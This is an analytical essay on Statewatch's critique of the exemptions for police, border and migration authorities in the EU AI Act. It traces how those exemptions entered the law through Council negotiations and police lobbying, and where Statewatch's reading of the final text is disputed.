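# Statewatch's critique of the policing and migration exemptions in the EU AI Act

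## The AI Act, Statewatch and the first warnings of 2022

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI. It bans a few uses of AI, sets conditions for a longer list of uses and leaves most of the rest alone. The Act also covers police, border and migration authorities, but several provisions remove, narrow or delay a ban or a duty for them. Statewatch, a civil liberties organisation in London, has tracked these exemptions since the law was a draft. It argues that they expose people already in a weak position, especially migrants and refugees, to systems that can seriously harm them. In May 2022 it published its first full study of the question, *A clear and present danger*, in which Kilpatrick and Jones (2022) set out what they thought the draft lacked. The text that became law two years later differs from that draft.

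### What the Act bans and what it regulates

The Act regulates the uses of AI more than the techniques behind it. It can ban face-matching software in a city square but impose hardly any duties on the same software when it unlocks a phone.

Article 5 lists the prohibited practices. The best-known one for police is real-time remote biometric identification in public places, which means identifying people at a distance, by their faces or other bodily features, as they walk past. Police may do this only to search for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent a grave threat such as a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in serious offences. No ban deals specifically with border control, but border agencies, like everyone else, may not use AI to build a face database by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or CCTV. *AI Act* (Pingen, 2023) lists that practice among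 the bans in the political deal on the law.

The Act allows high-risk systems under certain conditions. These systems include programs that police use to estimate whether someone will reoffend and programs that help officials examine asylum or visa applications. The provider (whoever develops the system or has it developed) must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, write technical documentation, build in logging, make human oversight possible and, generally, register the system in an EU database.

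Below that level, the Act sets lighter transparency duties, mostly to tell people that they are dealing with a machine. Chatbots that take crime reports from the public for the police or answer questions about visas must make this clear. The Act places almost no specific duties on AI that fits none of these descriptions.

The high-risk duties have not started yet. Legislators had planned them for August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved the date for police, border and similar uses to 2 December 2027. The original bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Two more bans, on AI that generates intimate images of people without their consent and on AI that generates child sexual abuse material, took effect on 2 December 2026.

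### Who makes an EU law, and when they made this one

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes a law. The European Parliament, which voters elect directly, and the Council, where ministers of the national governments sit, then amend it. Both have to approve the same text. They usually negotiate it in trilogues, closed meetings in which a few negotiators from the Parliament and the Council work out a compromise, with the Commission taking part. Outsiders can see the initial positions and the final text, but the negotiations are hard to reconstruct without the working papers.

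The Commission published its proposal for the AI Act in April 2021. Kilpatrick and Jones report that committees in the Parliament disagreed over who should lead on it. The internal market and civil liberties committees eventually shared the file, with Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache leading the work. In the Council, a working party on telecommunications handled the proposal, while the standing committee on internal security closely monitored what the law would mean for police.

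The Council settled its position in December 2022 and the Parliament in June 2023. The decisive meetings were starting by July, according to *Civil society calls on EU to protect people's rights* (2023) by European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups. Tudorache had guessed in early 2022 that talks with the Council could last up to 18 months, mainly because of facial recognition, but they took about six. The negotiators announced a deal on 9 December 2023, and the Parliament adopted the text on 13 March 2024. The Council approved it in May, and the Act, dated 13 June 2024, entered into force on 1 August.

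### Statewatch as analyst and campaigner

Statewatch dates from 1991. According to EDRi's *Member in the Spotlight*, it began when a small collective that had met in Strasbourg the year before started a bi-monthly bulletin on civil liberties, shortly before justice and home affairs became a formal part of EU business. It is now a registered charity funded by individual donations and grants from trusts. Its online archive holds more than 35,000 items, according to its *About* page.

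Much of EU policing and migration policy takes shape in papers that the institutions do not publish on their own initiative. Statewatch routinely requests these papers under EU law and puts what it receives online, along with leaked papers. Privacy International's *Statewatch* profile describes the purpose as letting readers consult the primary sources and reach their own conclusions. The 2022 study, for example, cites slides in which the Commission told national home affairs officials that the proposal aimed "to decrease administrative burden" on them, and links to a copy on Statewatch's site.

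Statewatch also takes sides. An older list of its objectives starts with monitoring and informing and ends with taking action. The 2022 study refers to "the state's repressive agencies" and to a struggle for migration justice, and it was written to accompany amendments that Statewatch had drafted with other human rights organisations. The timing was convenient and perhaps deliberate. *EU has spent over €340 million on border AI technology*, Statewatch's press release for the study, notes that members of the Parliament had until 18 May to submit amendments. The documents are still genuine, but a party to the dispute chose them and judged what would count as adequate protection.

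The joint amendments came out of a working group on AI and migration that later took the name #ProtectNotSurveil. Its organisers tell its history in the European AI & Society Fund's *Interview with #ProtectNotSurveil coalition*. The coalition, which includes Statewatch, campaigns for EU law to protect people on the move from harmful uses of AI.

### Fifty-one projects and €341 million

Jane Kilpatrick, then a researcher at Statewatch, wrote the study with the organisation's director, Chris Jones. They examined data on EU security research funding from 2007 to 2020 and found 51 projects that sought to develop technology for immigration and border control and involved "some element" of AI. The study's most quoted finding is that these projects received just over €341 million in public funding. About €181 million came from the research programme that ran until 2013 and €160 million from its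 successor, Horizon 2020. The projects included autonomous border robots, biometric identification devices and systems that gather and analyse data automatically.

Private companies received 48% of the money, research institutes 23%, universities 16% and public bodies 12%. The largest single recipient was KEMEA, a research centre under the Greek Ministry of Citizen Protection, which took part in 14 projects and received almost €11.4 million.

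The count seems to be solid evidence that the EU was paying for border AI long before it proposed to regulate any. It also shows that interior ministries, police forces and even defence ministries helped to develop the technology. The €341 million spent over fourteen years averages roughly €24 million a year, or a little under €7 million per project. By comparison, the EU's current research programme has €93 billion for seven years.

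The figure adds up the full funding of every project on the list, even those with only one machine-learning component, so it does not measure spending on AI itself. It leaves out spending by national governments and border agencies' purchases of finished products. The total also depends on which projects are counted. AlgorithmWatch's *No Access to Border Tech* gives more than €250 million for 49 projects between 2014 and 2022, against Statewatch's €160 million for 2014 to 2020. The two figures are compatible, since AlgorithmWatch covers two more years and counts border technology generally.

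A grant doesn't show that anyone used the result, either. AlgorithmWatch found that authorities in Greece had used surveillance outputs from a project called ANDROMEDA, and that components from two others, EFFECTOR and D4FLY, had gone into working border tools. All three are on Statewatch's list. But AlgorithmWatch also found that many of the tools it looked at did not work as intended. It belongs to #ProtectNotSurveil, as Statewatch does, so its findings are not an independent check on Statewatch's work. Finding out more is difficult because the EU agency that manages the grants often withholds or redacts project papers, including 170 pages of one grant agreement.

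Kilpatrick and Jones also report that Spain, Italy and Greece, which all have external borders in the south, were among the biggest recipients of the money. Greek institutions received more under Horizon 2020 than before, even though the total fell. Kilpatrick and Jones hypothesise that this reflects enthusiasm for border technology in those countries during the "migration crisis". The hypothesis is fairly weak, because France came second on the same list, and with only 51 projects a few large grants can change a country's rank.

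According to the press release's headline, €340 million was spent on technology "that new law fails to regulate". The sum is not evidence for the legal claim, which depends on the text of the proposal. By the study's own classification, the proposal did regulate some of these projects. One of them, iBorderCtrl, tried to detect lies from travellers' facial "micro gestures" and would have counted as high-risk.

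### What the study found missing, and what it asked for

The legal part of the study sorts existing and planned border systems by how the Commission's proposal would have treated them.

| Use of AI | Treatment under the proposal, according to the study | What the study asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Automated passport gates | Outside the law, apart from some components | High-risk |
| Profiling of travellers through EU visa and travel databases | Exempt, otherwise high-risk | A ban on such profiling, and an end to the exemption |
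| Lie detection and emotion recognition | High-risk | A ban |
| Forecasting of migration | Low risk | High-risk, with a ban where the aim is to stop people moving |
| Border surveillance with drones, towers and sensors | Low risk | High-risk |

The exemption for databases had the widest reach. The EU runs several large shared systems for visas, asylum, borders and policing, and the proposal exempted their AI components if these were on the market before a cut-off date, unless their design or purpose later changed significantly. Two of the systems, the Visa Information System and ETIAS (which screens visitors who do not need a visa), were about to start profiling people. Both were to use "screening rules", built from past refusals, overstays and similar data, to pick out applicants whom the authorities had no prior reason to suspect. The rules work on traits such as age range, nationality,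 place of residence and occupation. An official has to decide any case that ETIAS flags, but Kilpatrick and Jones doubt that this is enough of a safeguard, since the system's initial result can influence the official's judgement. They say the exemption could affect the data of hundreds of millions of people.

The study's concern about forecasting is how the forecasts are used. A prediction of where people will arrive can help an asylum agency prepare beds, but it can also help border guards carry out pushbacks, in which they force people back across a border without hearing their asylum claims. The study therefore calls for forecasting to be regulated in general and banned for some purposes. The label "low risk" probably understates the gap in regulation. In the proposal, that tier consisted of duties to inform people about chatbots, emotion recognition and similar systems. A program that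 forecasts arrivals does none of those things, so no duties would have applied to it.

The study also criticised the proposal's ban on live facial recognition, which it called "not really a prohibition at all". The ban had three exceptions and covered only law enforcement, so it did not apply to migration control. Police could still run recorded CCTV footage through the same software afterwards. Another complaint was that the Commission could use a simplified procedure to add new uses to the high-risk list but not to the list of bans.

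The proposal mostly required authorities using the systems to follow the provider's instructions, and to suspend a system if they had "reasons to consider" that it posed a risk. Kilpatrick and Jones respond with the example of Frontex, the EU's border agency. Frontex faced years of criticism for its work at the Hungarian border, some of it from its own advisory forum on human rights, but suspended operations there only in 2021, after the EU's Court of Justice had ruled against Hungary's asylum legislation. If an agency needs a court judgment before it has "reasons to consider", the duty to suspend offers little protection. This seems one of the study's better arguments, because it relies on how an agency behaved rather than on a guess about future technology.

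The study contains mistakes that matter to anyone quoting it. One table classes software that recognises an asylum seeker's dialect as high-risk, while another puts it outside the law's scope. In one place the study recommends classing software that searches asylum seekers' phones as high-risk, and in another it recommends a ban. It also gives the funding for a single research project as almost €8 billion, which must mean million, since all 51 projects together received €341 million.

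## How the exemptions entered the law

In *Automating Authority*, its report on AI in EU policing and border control, Statewatch blames most of the exemptions in the final Act on lobbying by the police and pressure from governments, with France playing a key role (Jones and Lanneau, 2025). Drafts, minutes and leaks from 2021 to 2023 support much of this account. But the Commission wrote two of the disputed provisions itself, and the trilogues, which opened on 14 June 2023, cut back some of what governments had asked for. Most of the provisions predate the trilogues.

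| Provision | First appearance | Effect of the 2023 trilogues |
|---|---|---|
| Delay for large-scale EU IT systems | Commission proposal, April 2021 | Gave it an end date |
| Exceptions to the ban on live biometric identification | Commission proposal, April 2021; wider in the Council's 2022 position | Narrowed them |
| "Sensitive operational data" | Czech draft in the Council, September 2022 | Kept the term and used it in more places |
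| National security exclusion | Council drafts, by November 2022 | Kept it, after changes of wording |
| Closed part of the EU database | October 2023; the Council's 2022 position had no registration at all | Created it |
| Police exceptions to the newer bans | 2023, in reply to bans that the Parliament wanted | Created them along with the bans |

### Two provisions from the Commission

The delay in applying the Act to the EU's shared databases was more generous in the Commission's proposal than in the final law. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) sets out the institutions' positions. It is a note to the member states' ambassadors from Spain, which then held the Council's six-month rotating presidency. The Commission proposed to exempt AI components introduced before a cut-off date one year after the Act began to apply.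 Only an amendment to a database's own legislation could bring those components under the Act.

That exemption had no end date. The Parliament wanted to delete it and make all the systems comply by August 2028, four years after the Act's entry into force. Spain suggested keeping it with a deadline far enough away "not to jeopardise their operation". In the trilogues, the negotiators settled on the end of 2030, which is a long delay but shorter than the original open-ended exemption. The stated reason for the delay was to keep the databases running.

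The Commission also wrote the first exceptions to the ban on live biometric identification. These let police use the technology to look for victims of any crime, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and find suspects in any of the 32 types of offence covered by the European Arrest Warrant, the EU's fast-track extradition scheme.

The Council then widened this list in its position of December 2022. According to *CDT Europe's AI Bulletin* (Ceraulo and Reis, 2023), a newsletter from a digital rights group, the Council added threats to health and to critical infrastructure, and all offences that carry a sentence of at least five years. It also declared that border control areas were not "publicly accessible", so the ban would not apply to them. heise online's *AI Regulation* reports that the Council would also let authorities use the technology on people who refuse or are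 unable to identify themselves during an identity check.

### What the Council added in 2022

Interior ministers took an early interest in the AI Act, although they did not control the file in the Council. *Artificial intelligence from a law enforcement perspective* (2023), a Council of the EU paper for the standing committee on internal security, reports that justice and interior ministers called for a more detailed assessment of what the Act would mean for their sector in June 2021, seven weeks after it was proposed. Slovenia, as the next Presidency, held a committee discussion in July and a day-long online workshop in September about the worries of the "internal security communities".

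From the second half of 2022, the committee received regular updates. In February 2023, the Swedish Presidency urged governments to agree on their internal security positions and take them into the other working groups. Statewatch's *Exceptions, loopholes and carve-outs* quotes a Swedish discussion paper that called for "a positive narrative" about security needs in digital policy. Ministries coordinate like this on many laws, but here it gave police interests a chance to influence the text well before the Parliament had a position.

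"Sensitive operational data" entered the text in September 2022, in the third compromise draft that the Czech Presidency circulated. Statewatch's *Council Presidency seeks more secrecy over police use of AI technology* reported the change about a week later and listed the six articles, numbered as in the draft, where the Czechs had taken such data out of a duty:

- Article 29(4), on users of a system warning its provider or distributor about risks
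- Article 47(2), on national authorities telling the Commission when they let a system skip the usual check that it complies with the law
- Article 53(5), on annual reports about regulatory sandboxes, the supervised environments for testing AI
- Article 54(1)(j), on published summaries of sandbox projects
- Article 61(2), on monitoring how a system performs once it is on the market
- Article 70(2), on the exchange of information between the authorities that enforce the Act

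The two sandbox provisions and Article 70(2) also covered the data of border, immigration and asylum authorities. One possible reason for such a carve-out is that a police force that finds a fault in its software should warn the maker, but shouldn't have to hand over its files on an open investigation. At the time, Statewatch asked how broad the term was and whether it included algorithms as well as data.

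Statewatch's *Automating Authority* calls it "unclear when or by whom" the term entered the text, although Statewatch had reported both in a 2022 article. It is still unclear who asked the Czech Presidency for the change, since a Presidency drafts for all the governments. The Czech text said it had "made explicit" the carve-out, so the drafters may have thought the protection already existed.

The Council's 2022 position also excluded national security and defence from the law's scope, as eucrim's *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act* records. The Commission had excluded only military uses. The best evidence on who wanted this change comes from Investigate Europe, whose journalists analysed more than 100 documents from closed meetings of the member states' ambassadors. On 18 November 2022 the French representative told the others that the exclusion of security and defence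 "must be maintained at all costs", so it must already have been in the draft. Eight governments backed France at a later meeting: Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Finland, Hungary, Italy, Lithuania, Romania and Sweden.

These governments had a serious legal argument. Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union leaves national security to each member state as its "sole responsibility", so the EU arguably had no power to regulate it. ECNL's *EU reaches agreement on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), a statement by a legal campaign group, objects that a blanket exclusion goes further than the treaties do. Hardly anyone disputes the principle, but there is disagreement over how far it extends, for example when a private company does the work for a government.

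In the third big change of 2022, Ceraulo and Reis report, the Council completely waived the duty to register systems used in policing, migration, asylum and border control in the EU database. Nobody had yet settled on a closed section, so police systems would have been missing from the register.

Investigate Europe describes France as having "strategically engineered" amendments, and the minutes show France pressing hard. But the Council adopted its position unanimously on 6 December 2022. France needed the other governments' support, and many of them seem to have wanted the same things.

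### The police groups and their claim of credit

In May 2022 the European Police Chiefs Convention, which brings together the heads of Europe's police forces, also issued a public statement calling for specific exemptions for the police. Jones and Lanneau call the statement the "public face" of a broader, secret effort. Their evidence for the secret effort is mainly about the European Clearing Board.

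National units link each country's police to Europol, the EU's police agency. In 2020, on a German initiative, the heads of these units set up the Board, through which national forces steer the work of Europol's Innovation Lab. The Board's Strategic Group on AI, led jointly by France and the Netherlands, met at least 19 times between the proposal and the adoption of the Act, and the Act was on the agenda at all but one of those meetings.

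The agendas that Statewatch obtained show that the group followed the Council closely. In March 2022 it was writing a "two pager" on its position while the telecoms working party prepared to discuss the articles on policing. In July it discussed a document drafted for that working party. By March 2023 it had moved on to the Parliament and was going through the proposed bans one at a time.

In a February 2023 planning document, the EU Innovation Hub for Internal Security, a network of EU agencies that Europol's lab hosts, claimed that the group's contribution "triggered important changes in the Council position on the AI Act". The changes it lists concern the definition of AI, the classification of systems, remote biometrics, fingerprinting and an exception from the mandatory publishing of police systems.

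A lobby's claim of credit is weak evidence by itself, and the Hub had a reason to present the work as a success because it kept asking for a bigger budget and more staff. Interior ministries wanted many of the same changes and might have got them anyway. Statewatch accepts that it can't verify the claim from its documents. But the timing fits, and two items on the list, the wider exceptions for biometrics and the waiver from registration, match the Council's position of December 2022. The group probably had some influence, but nobody can tell from these documents how much.

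The claim also concerns only the Council's position, months before the trilogues, so it can't explain the final compromise. The list omits the national security exclusion and the delay for databases, and it doesn't mention "sensitive operational data" by name.

Computer Weekly reports that, outside the Clearing Board, Europol officials also urged the Commission to make sure police could use AI tools in investigations and avoid limits in the Act.

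### The arguments for the exemptions

Governments made many of their arguments in confidential papers and meetings, where they had less reason to perform for the public. The most concrete argument is in a French paper of 24 November 2023. France considered it "very important" that police could search for a person by a sign of religious belief or political opinion, such as a badge, when that person was involved in violent extremism or posed a terrorist risk. Software that finds a badge would clearly help officers who have its description and hours of video to search. But a ban on sorting people by their biometric data might not have stopped them from using it, because a badge isn't a bodily feature.

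In October 2023, Spain's ambassador defended predictive policing as "an important tool" for effective law enforcement, and the Presidency's note from that month contains almost the same sentence. Spain also had its own use of crime-prediction algorithms to protect. According to Investigate Europe, it and the Netherlands are the only EU countries that admit to using them. In November 2023, Ireland, the Czech Republic and Finland also argued against a complete ban.

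Greece demanded an "explicit exclusion" of prisons and border zones from the ban on live biometric identification. Investigate Europe, which reports the demand, gives no reason for it, though Greece has long been one of the main countries where migrants arrive. Denmark accepted that some bans could be right but wanted them to be proportionate and to apply only where there was a risk of discrimination. The Netherlands, Portugal and Slovakia took similar positions.

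The French delegation also made an economic argument, warning that if the rules were too strict, companies might move to regions "where fundamental rights did not play a role". This is an argument against strict regulation in general, and does little to justify separate exceptions for the police.

The Council of the EU paper of May 2023 makes a broader case. It says that criminals can use chatbots for fraud, malicious code and the grooming of children, and that the same technology can help investigators who are new to an area of crime or have a lot of public material to read. The paper accepts that these tools raise problems for fundamental rights, and in response it points to a set of accountability principles for police AI. Europol and a research partner developed the principles, consulting more than 6,000 people in 30 countries, and police forces can use a web tool to assess themselves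 against them. Statewatch objects that this is self-regulation. Self-assessment could work alongside outside checks, but it can't replace them.

The governments sometimes argued that a use of AI was harmless. The Parliament wanted to class programs that forecast migration as high-risk, as Kilpatrick and Jones had asked in 2022. The Spanish Presidency proposed dropping the idea because the effect on fundamental rights "appears to be negligible". It didn't discuss Statewatch's worry that border guards could use the forecasts to learn where to stop people.

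### The bargain of late 2023

The Parliament's position of June 2023 banned live biometric identification in public without exception. It also added bans on predictive policing, on emotion recognition in policing, border control, workplaces and schools, and on sorting people by sensitive traits. The Commission had proposed none of these additional bans, so the exceptions to them later negotiated for police are gaps in protections that the Parliament had introduced.

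In October the Spanish Presidency proposed a package in which the Parliament would give up some of its bans, the uses concerned would be classed as high-risk instead, and the EU might add some monitoring. The Council of the EU note also proposed that the Parliament accept all of the Council's exceptions for police apart from the waiver from registration and the open-ended delay for databases, on which Spain was willing to compromise.

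For the register, Spain suggested either limited entries in the public database or full registration in a closed part. A footnote mentioned a Washington State law that requires public accountability reports from the police. The closed option prevailed and appears as a Commission compromise in the Council's list of demands from the December talks. Henning's *Die Wunschliste der Mitgliedstaaten* published that list in full on the German site netzpolitik.org. Several of its clauses on "sensitive operational data" are already labelled "draft agreement", so the negotiators had apparently more or less settled them before the last session.

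The list of crimes that justify live identification changed several times. In October, Spain proposed cutting the Commission's list from 32 crimes to 16. In late November, France, Italy, Cyprus, Estonia, Latvia, Bulgaria and Hungary pushed for a wider scope, and the Council's December list had 19. It added computer crime, environmental crime, the seizure of aircraft or ships and trafficking in cultural goods, and dropped racism and xenophobia. The Act lists 16 crimes, including environmental crime.

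The final talks began at 3 p.m. on Wednesday 6 December. According to Agence Europe, a Brussels news agency, the first session lasted 22 hours and settled the rules for general-purpose AI. An official who was there told Investigate Europe that the negotiators were exhausted and reached the bans only at six in the morning. Spain was in a hurry because European elections were coming and Hungary would take over the Presidency in mid-2024.

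ECNL says that the Presidency pressed the Parliament, after a night without sleep, to accept far-reaching compromises that preparatory meetings had not discussed. That may be true of particular wordings, but tiredness probably mattered less than accounts of a single sleepless session suggest. The October note had put the bans, police exceptions and national security on the agenda six weeks earlier, with possible compromises for each. The talks also paused from 1 p.m. on Thursday until 9 a.m. on Friday, and the deal came shortly before midnight that day.

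The Parliament's side was also divided. Henning, citing reports by the news site Euractiv, writes that Tudorache and Iratxe García Pérez supported the Council's demands for a time. García Pérez led the Social Democrats in the Parliament, and her party was in government in Spain. Benifei apparently resisted. The Parliament's team eventually drew up a counter-list with more bans.

Some last-minute changes favoured the Parliament. The Council's list gave police 48 hours to request authorisation after an urgent use of live identification, and the Act gives them 24. Other changes went against the Parliament, including the addition of national security to the exemption for whole AI systems, which in the Council's list mentions only military and defence purposes. The Act's ban on sorting people by sensitive traits also has a sentence about police data that is not in the list. Statewatch suspects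 that this sentence is unclear because of the rush, which seems plausible.

Agence Europe headlined its report on the Friday session "Victory for the EU Council on security issues". Defending the result, Benifei said the law would put rights and freedoms at the heart of the technology's development, and Carme Artigas, the Spanish state secretary for AI, spoke of an "extremely delicate balance" between innovation and fundamental rights. The official who talked to Investigate Europe was proud that an independent national authority would have to authorise "every product". That is an overstatement, because the authorisations are mainly for biometric identification. Angela Müller of AlgorithmWatch thought the Council had wanted to promote some of the most foolish systems imaginable. She acknowledged that the compromise had many more bans than the Commission's draft, but said it also had quite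 a few loopholes.

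## What Statewatch found in the final text, and where its reading is disputed

Jones and Lanneau finished *Automating Authority* in February 2025. Its legal chapter concludes that the exemptions in the final Act will make it extremely difficult to supervise how police and migration authorities use AI. Statewatch's press release, *EU's secretive "security AI" plans need critical, democratic scrutiny, says new report*, adds that high-risk systems used by EU and national authorities have a "total exemption" until at least 2031.

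The chapter identifies the gaps well, but it often presents general rules as concessions to the police, even though banks and employers can rely on several of the same provisions.

| Rule | Article | Who can rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| National security exclusion | 2(3) | Anyone, if that is the only purpose |
| Exclusion of foreign partners | 2(4) | Foreign authorities and international organisations that cooperate on policing and justice |
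| Exceptions to the ban on live biometric identification | 5(1)(h) | Police |
| Classing a listed system as not high-risk | 6(3) | Everyone |
| Internal checks in place of an outside assessor | 43(2) | Providers of most listed high-risk systems, including those for hiring and credit |
| Urgent use before authorisation | 46(2) | Police and civil protection |
| Closed part of the EU database | 49(4) | Police, migration, asylum and border systems |
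| Testing without consent | 60(4)(i) | Police |
| Limits on sharing information between supervisors | 78(3) | Police, border, immigration and asylum authorities |
| Limits on the right to an explanation | 86(2) | Anyone with an exception in other law |
| Delay for large-scale EU IT systems | 111(1) | The EU's border, migration and police databases |
| Delay for older high-risk systems | 111(2) | Everyone, with a deadline for public bodies |

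### Uses and people outside the Act

Article 2(3) excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Statewatch warns that police can benefit too, because the exclusion depends on the purpose and not on the agency. Investigate Europe gives the example of police using AI to watch a climate demonstration because of national security concerns. The word "exclusively", which Statewatch leaves out, narrows the exclusion. Under recital 24, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a system that also serves ordinary policing has to comply with the Act. But the police would normally be the first to decide whether a demonstration threatens national security, and outsiders might never hear about that decision.

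Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, told Investigate Europe that the national security exclusion contradicts 2020 and 2022 rulings by the EU's Court of Justice on telecoms data kept for national security. By her account, private companies that do national security work remain subject to EU law, and governments must justify any exception. Those rulings interpreted an older privacy law, whereas the AI Act expressly excludes national security work by any type of entity. That wording may defeat her argument, unless the court finds that it exceeds what the treaties allow.

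Statewatch also worries about "data-laundering", in which a European police force could send data to Interpol and then use results that the Act would not have let it produce itself. Interpol is building an analysis platform called INSIGHT, with planned face matching and "predictive analytics". Article 2(4) is narrower than this worry suggests, because it exempts the foreign authority or international organisation, and recital 22 keeps European authorities responsible for using the results lawfully. Statewatch considers it an open question who judges whether the partner's safeguards are adequate, but the recital gives that task to the European supervisors, though in practice they can hardly inspect a database in Washington.

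Statewatch writes, in quotation marks, that the Act "does not apply to affected persons outside the Union", but the Act has no such sentence. Article 2(1)(g) lists affected persons in the EU among those to whom the Act applies. Other points of the article cover the companies that provide AI systems and the authorities that use them, wherever the people they assess may be. The Act therefore still protects people outside the EU, although they seem unable to invoke its rights directly. A visa applicant in Nairobi probably can't demand an explanation under the Act, but the authority still has to use a system with sound data and human oversight.

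### The "total exemption" until 2030

The phrase is wrong. Article 111(1) gives the AI components of the EU's large-scale databases until 31 December 2030 to comply, if they were on the market or in use before 2 August 2027. But it expressly keeps Article 5 in force, so that article's bans have applied to these components since February 2025.

The press release also applies the delay too broadly, to national authorities in general. Their older systems come under Article 111(2), which exempts any high-risk system from before a cut-off date until its design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, and they too remain subject to the bans. A police force that buys a new type of system after the cut-off gets no delay. Statewatch is right that an unchanged system in private use could stay outside the high-risk rules permanently, but that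 mostly helps businesses.

Legislators have since allowed more systems to benefit from this delay. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending law that postponed the high-risk duties, moved the cut-off for police and migration systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 and kept the 2030 deadline. It also states that once one unit of a model is lawfully on the market, identical units sold later share the delay. A police force could therefore buy face-matching software in 2029 and leave most of the duties until August 2030, if the maker had launched it before December 2027 and not changed its design. The amending law, in force since 27 July 2026 according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), does not change Article 111(1).

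### Bans with exceptions

On 4 February 2025, two days after the bans took effect, the Commission published guidelines on how to interpret them. The guidelines don't bind the courts. Statewatch's analysis predates them and refers to them as forthcoming.

Article 5(1)(d) bans AI that predicts whether a person will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits. Police may still use such software to support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. As Statewatch explains, police can't run the software over a large dataset to pick out suspects, but they can run it on someone they already have good reason to suspect. Investigate Europe says that human oversight is enough, which omits the requirement for facts.

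The guidelines give the example of a banned system that predicts terrorism solely from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. Adding a token variable would not exempt such a system, because any additional information must meaningfully affect the prediction. Predictions about places generally remain legal, even though they can lead police to send more patrols to the same neighbourhoods.

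According to Statewatch, the ban on crime prediction doesn't extend to immigration, asylum or border control. That is true of predicting whether someone will overstay a visa, for example, where overstaying is not a crime. But the ban depends on what the software predicts, so a border agency may not use software to predict who will commit a crime either. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in EU institutions, told the Commission that excluding administrative offences from the ban was unconvincing in light of EU case law. EU courts decide whether an offence is criminal by its nature and the severity of the penalty, whatever national law calls it. The Commission kept the exclusion.

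The ban on biometric categorisation in Article 5(1)(g) prohibits using people's bodily features to infer characteristics such as race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation. Its last sentence, on police data, can mean either that police may label and filter datasets they hold lawfully, or that the ban doesn't apply to police categorisation at all. Statewatch prefers the second reading because the Spanish version supports it. The European Data Protection Supervisor warned against treating the sentence as a general exception, and is probably right. All language versions of an EU law have equal authority, so the Spanish one can't settle the matter, and recital 30 gives the harmless example of sorting images by hair or eye colour. Until a court decides, police forces can still choose either reading.

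Under Article 5(5), the exceptions for live biometric identification apply only in countries that pass a law allowing them. Police then need a prior rights assessment and authorisation from a court or independent authority. In urgent cases they can start before getting authorisation, but must stop and delete the results if it is refused. Statewatch reported in early 2025 that Sweden and the Czech Republic were planning such laws. Ireland and Denmark have opt-outs from EU police cooperation and aren't bound by several of the bans as they apply to police, though Statewatch mentions only Ireland.

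Hungary tested the limits of this ban in March 2025, when it allowed police to use facial recognition against people who commit petty offences, including attending a banned march such as Budapest Pride. Petty offences are not among the Act's 16 crimes, so the Act bars police from identifying marchers live. Police may be able to compare photographs with a database later, but the Act doesn't specify how long they must wait, only that "limited short delays" still count as live use. More than two dozen organisations and individuals, including Statewatch, had asked the Commission to require a delay of at least 24 hours. Statewatch's *EU: Human rights must be "central guiding basis" for new AI guidelines* reproduces their statement.

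The ban has a further gap at the border. Fathallah (2026), in *The EU AI Act and the violent logics of border AI*, writes that border zones don't count as publicly accessible spaces. The exclusion in Recital 19 is for "border control", which suggests checkpoints more than whole regions. Other EU law restricts the use of biometric data even at checkpoints. Individual risk assessments of migrants are on the Act's high-risk list, contrary to Fathallah's claim that the Act lowers their risk class. Only migration forecasting is missing from the list.

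Emotion recognition is the clearest case of a ban that does not cover police and border guards. Article 5(1)(f) applies only to workplaces and education. The EDPS observed that the reason for the ban, an imbalance of power, applies even more strongly to policing and migration. This is a good objection to the legislators' choice, but the ban as written still excludes those areas. However, under Recital 63, which mentions lie detectors, classifying such a system as high-risk does not make it lawful, so an interior ministry would still need a legal basis elsewhere.

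### Secrecy

Police and migration authorities and their suppliers register high-risk systems in a part of the EU database that only the Commission and supervisors can see. They also provide less information than others do, so even the supervisors can't learn from the database what data a system uses or how it works. Statewatch accepts that police must keep particular investigations secret but argues that the public should know what methods they have. The argument seems sound, because a suspect would learn very little from a public entry with a product's name and general purpose.

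Statewatch writes in its summary that the right to an explanation does not apply to law enforcement, but its detailed analysis is more careful. Article 86 gives people affected by a high-risk system's decision a right to a clear explanation unless EU or national law contains an exception, which must itself comply with EU law. In a 2022 judgment on air passenger data, C-817/19, the Court of Justice required that people be able to understand how the screening criteria and programs work so that they can decide whether to challenge them, and warned that opaque AI might make this impossible. A blanket police exception would therefore be hard to defend.

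The duty to tell people that a high-risk system helped decide their case has a separate exception for police. They can delay or withhold the information under the data protection rules that apply to them, for example to protect an investigation. Migration authorities can't rely on those rules when they handle visas or asylum claims.

Police may test AI on people without their consent if asking for it would make the test impossible. Statewatch sees no reasonable justification for this. The test must not have any negative effect on the people involved, the police must delete their data afterwards, and a supervisor must approve the plan. These safeguards are substantial as written, but people who don't know about a test can't report that it harmed them. Border agencies that test systems for immigration purposes still need consent, but their tests are registered in the closed part of the database.

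### Self-assessment and supervision

Under Article 6(3), a provider can decide that a system on the high-risk list isn't high-risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. In an internal paper quoted by Investigate Europe, the Parliament's legal service objected to the "high level of subjectivity left to companies". Police get no special treatment under this rule, and they may benefit less from it than others because a system that profiles people is always high-risk. Tools that transcribe asylum interviews or sort documents are more likely to avoid being classified as high-risk.

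In 2025 the Commission proposed ending registration for these self-exempted systems. The final amending law keeps registration but drops the required summary of the provider's reasons. This changes little for police and migration systems, since their entries never had to include the reasons. Supervisors can still request the written assessment. The Commission's guidelines on the classification were due by February 2026, but Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus* reports that drafts appeared only around the time of the amending law in July.

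Statewatch also criticises the Act for letting providers of police and migration systems check their own compliance. Providers of systems for schools, hiring and credit also check their own. Biometric systems are the main exception. If a police or migration authority's biometric system needs an outside check, the data protection authority does it instead of a private assessor, which is arguably stricter.

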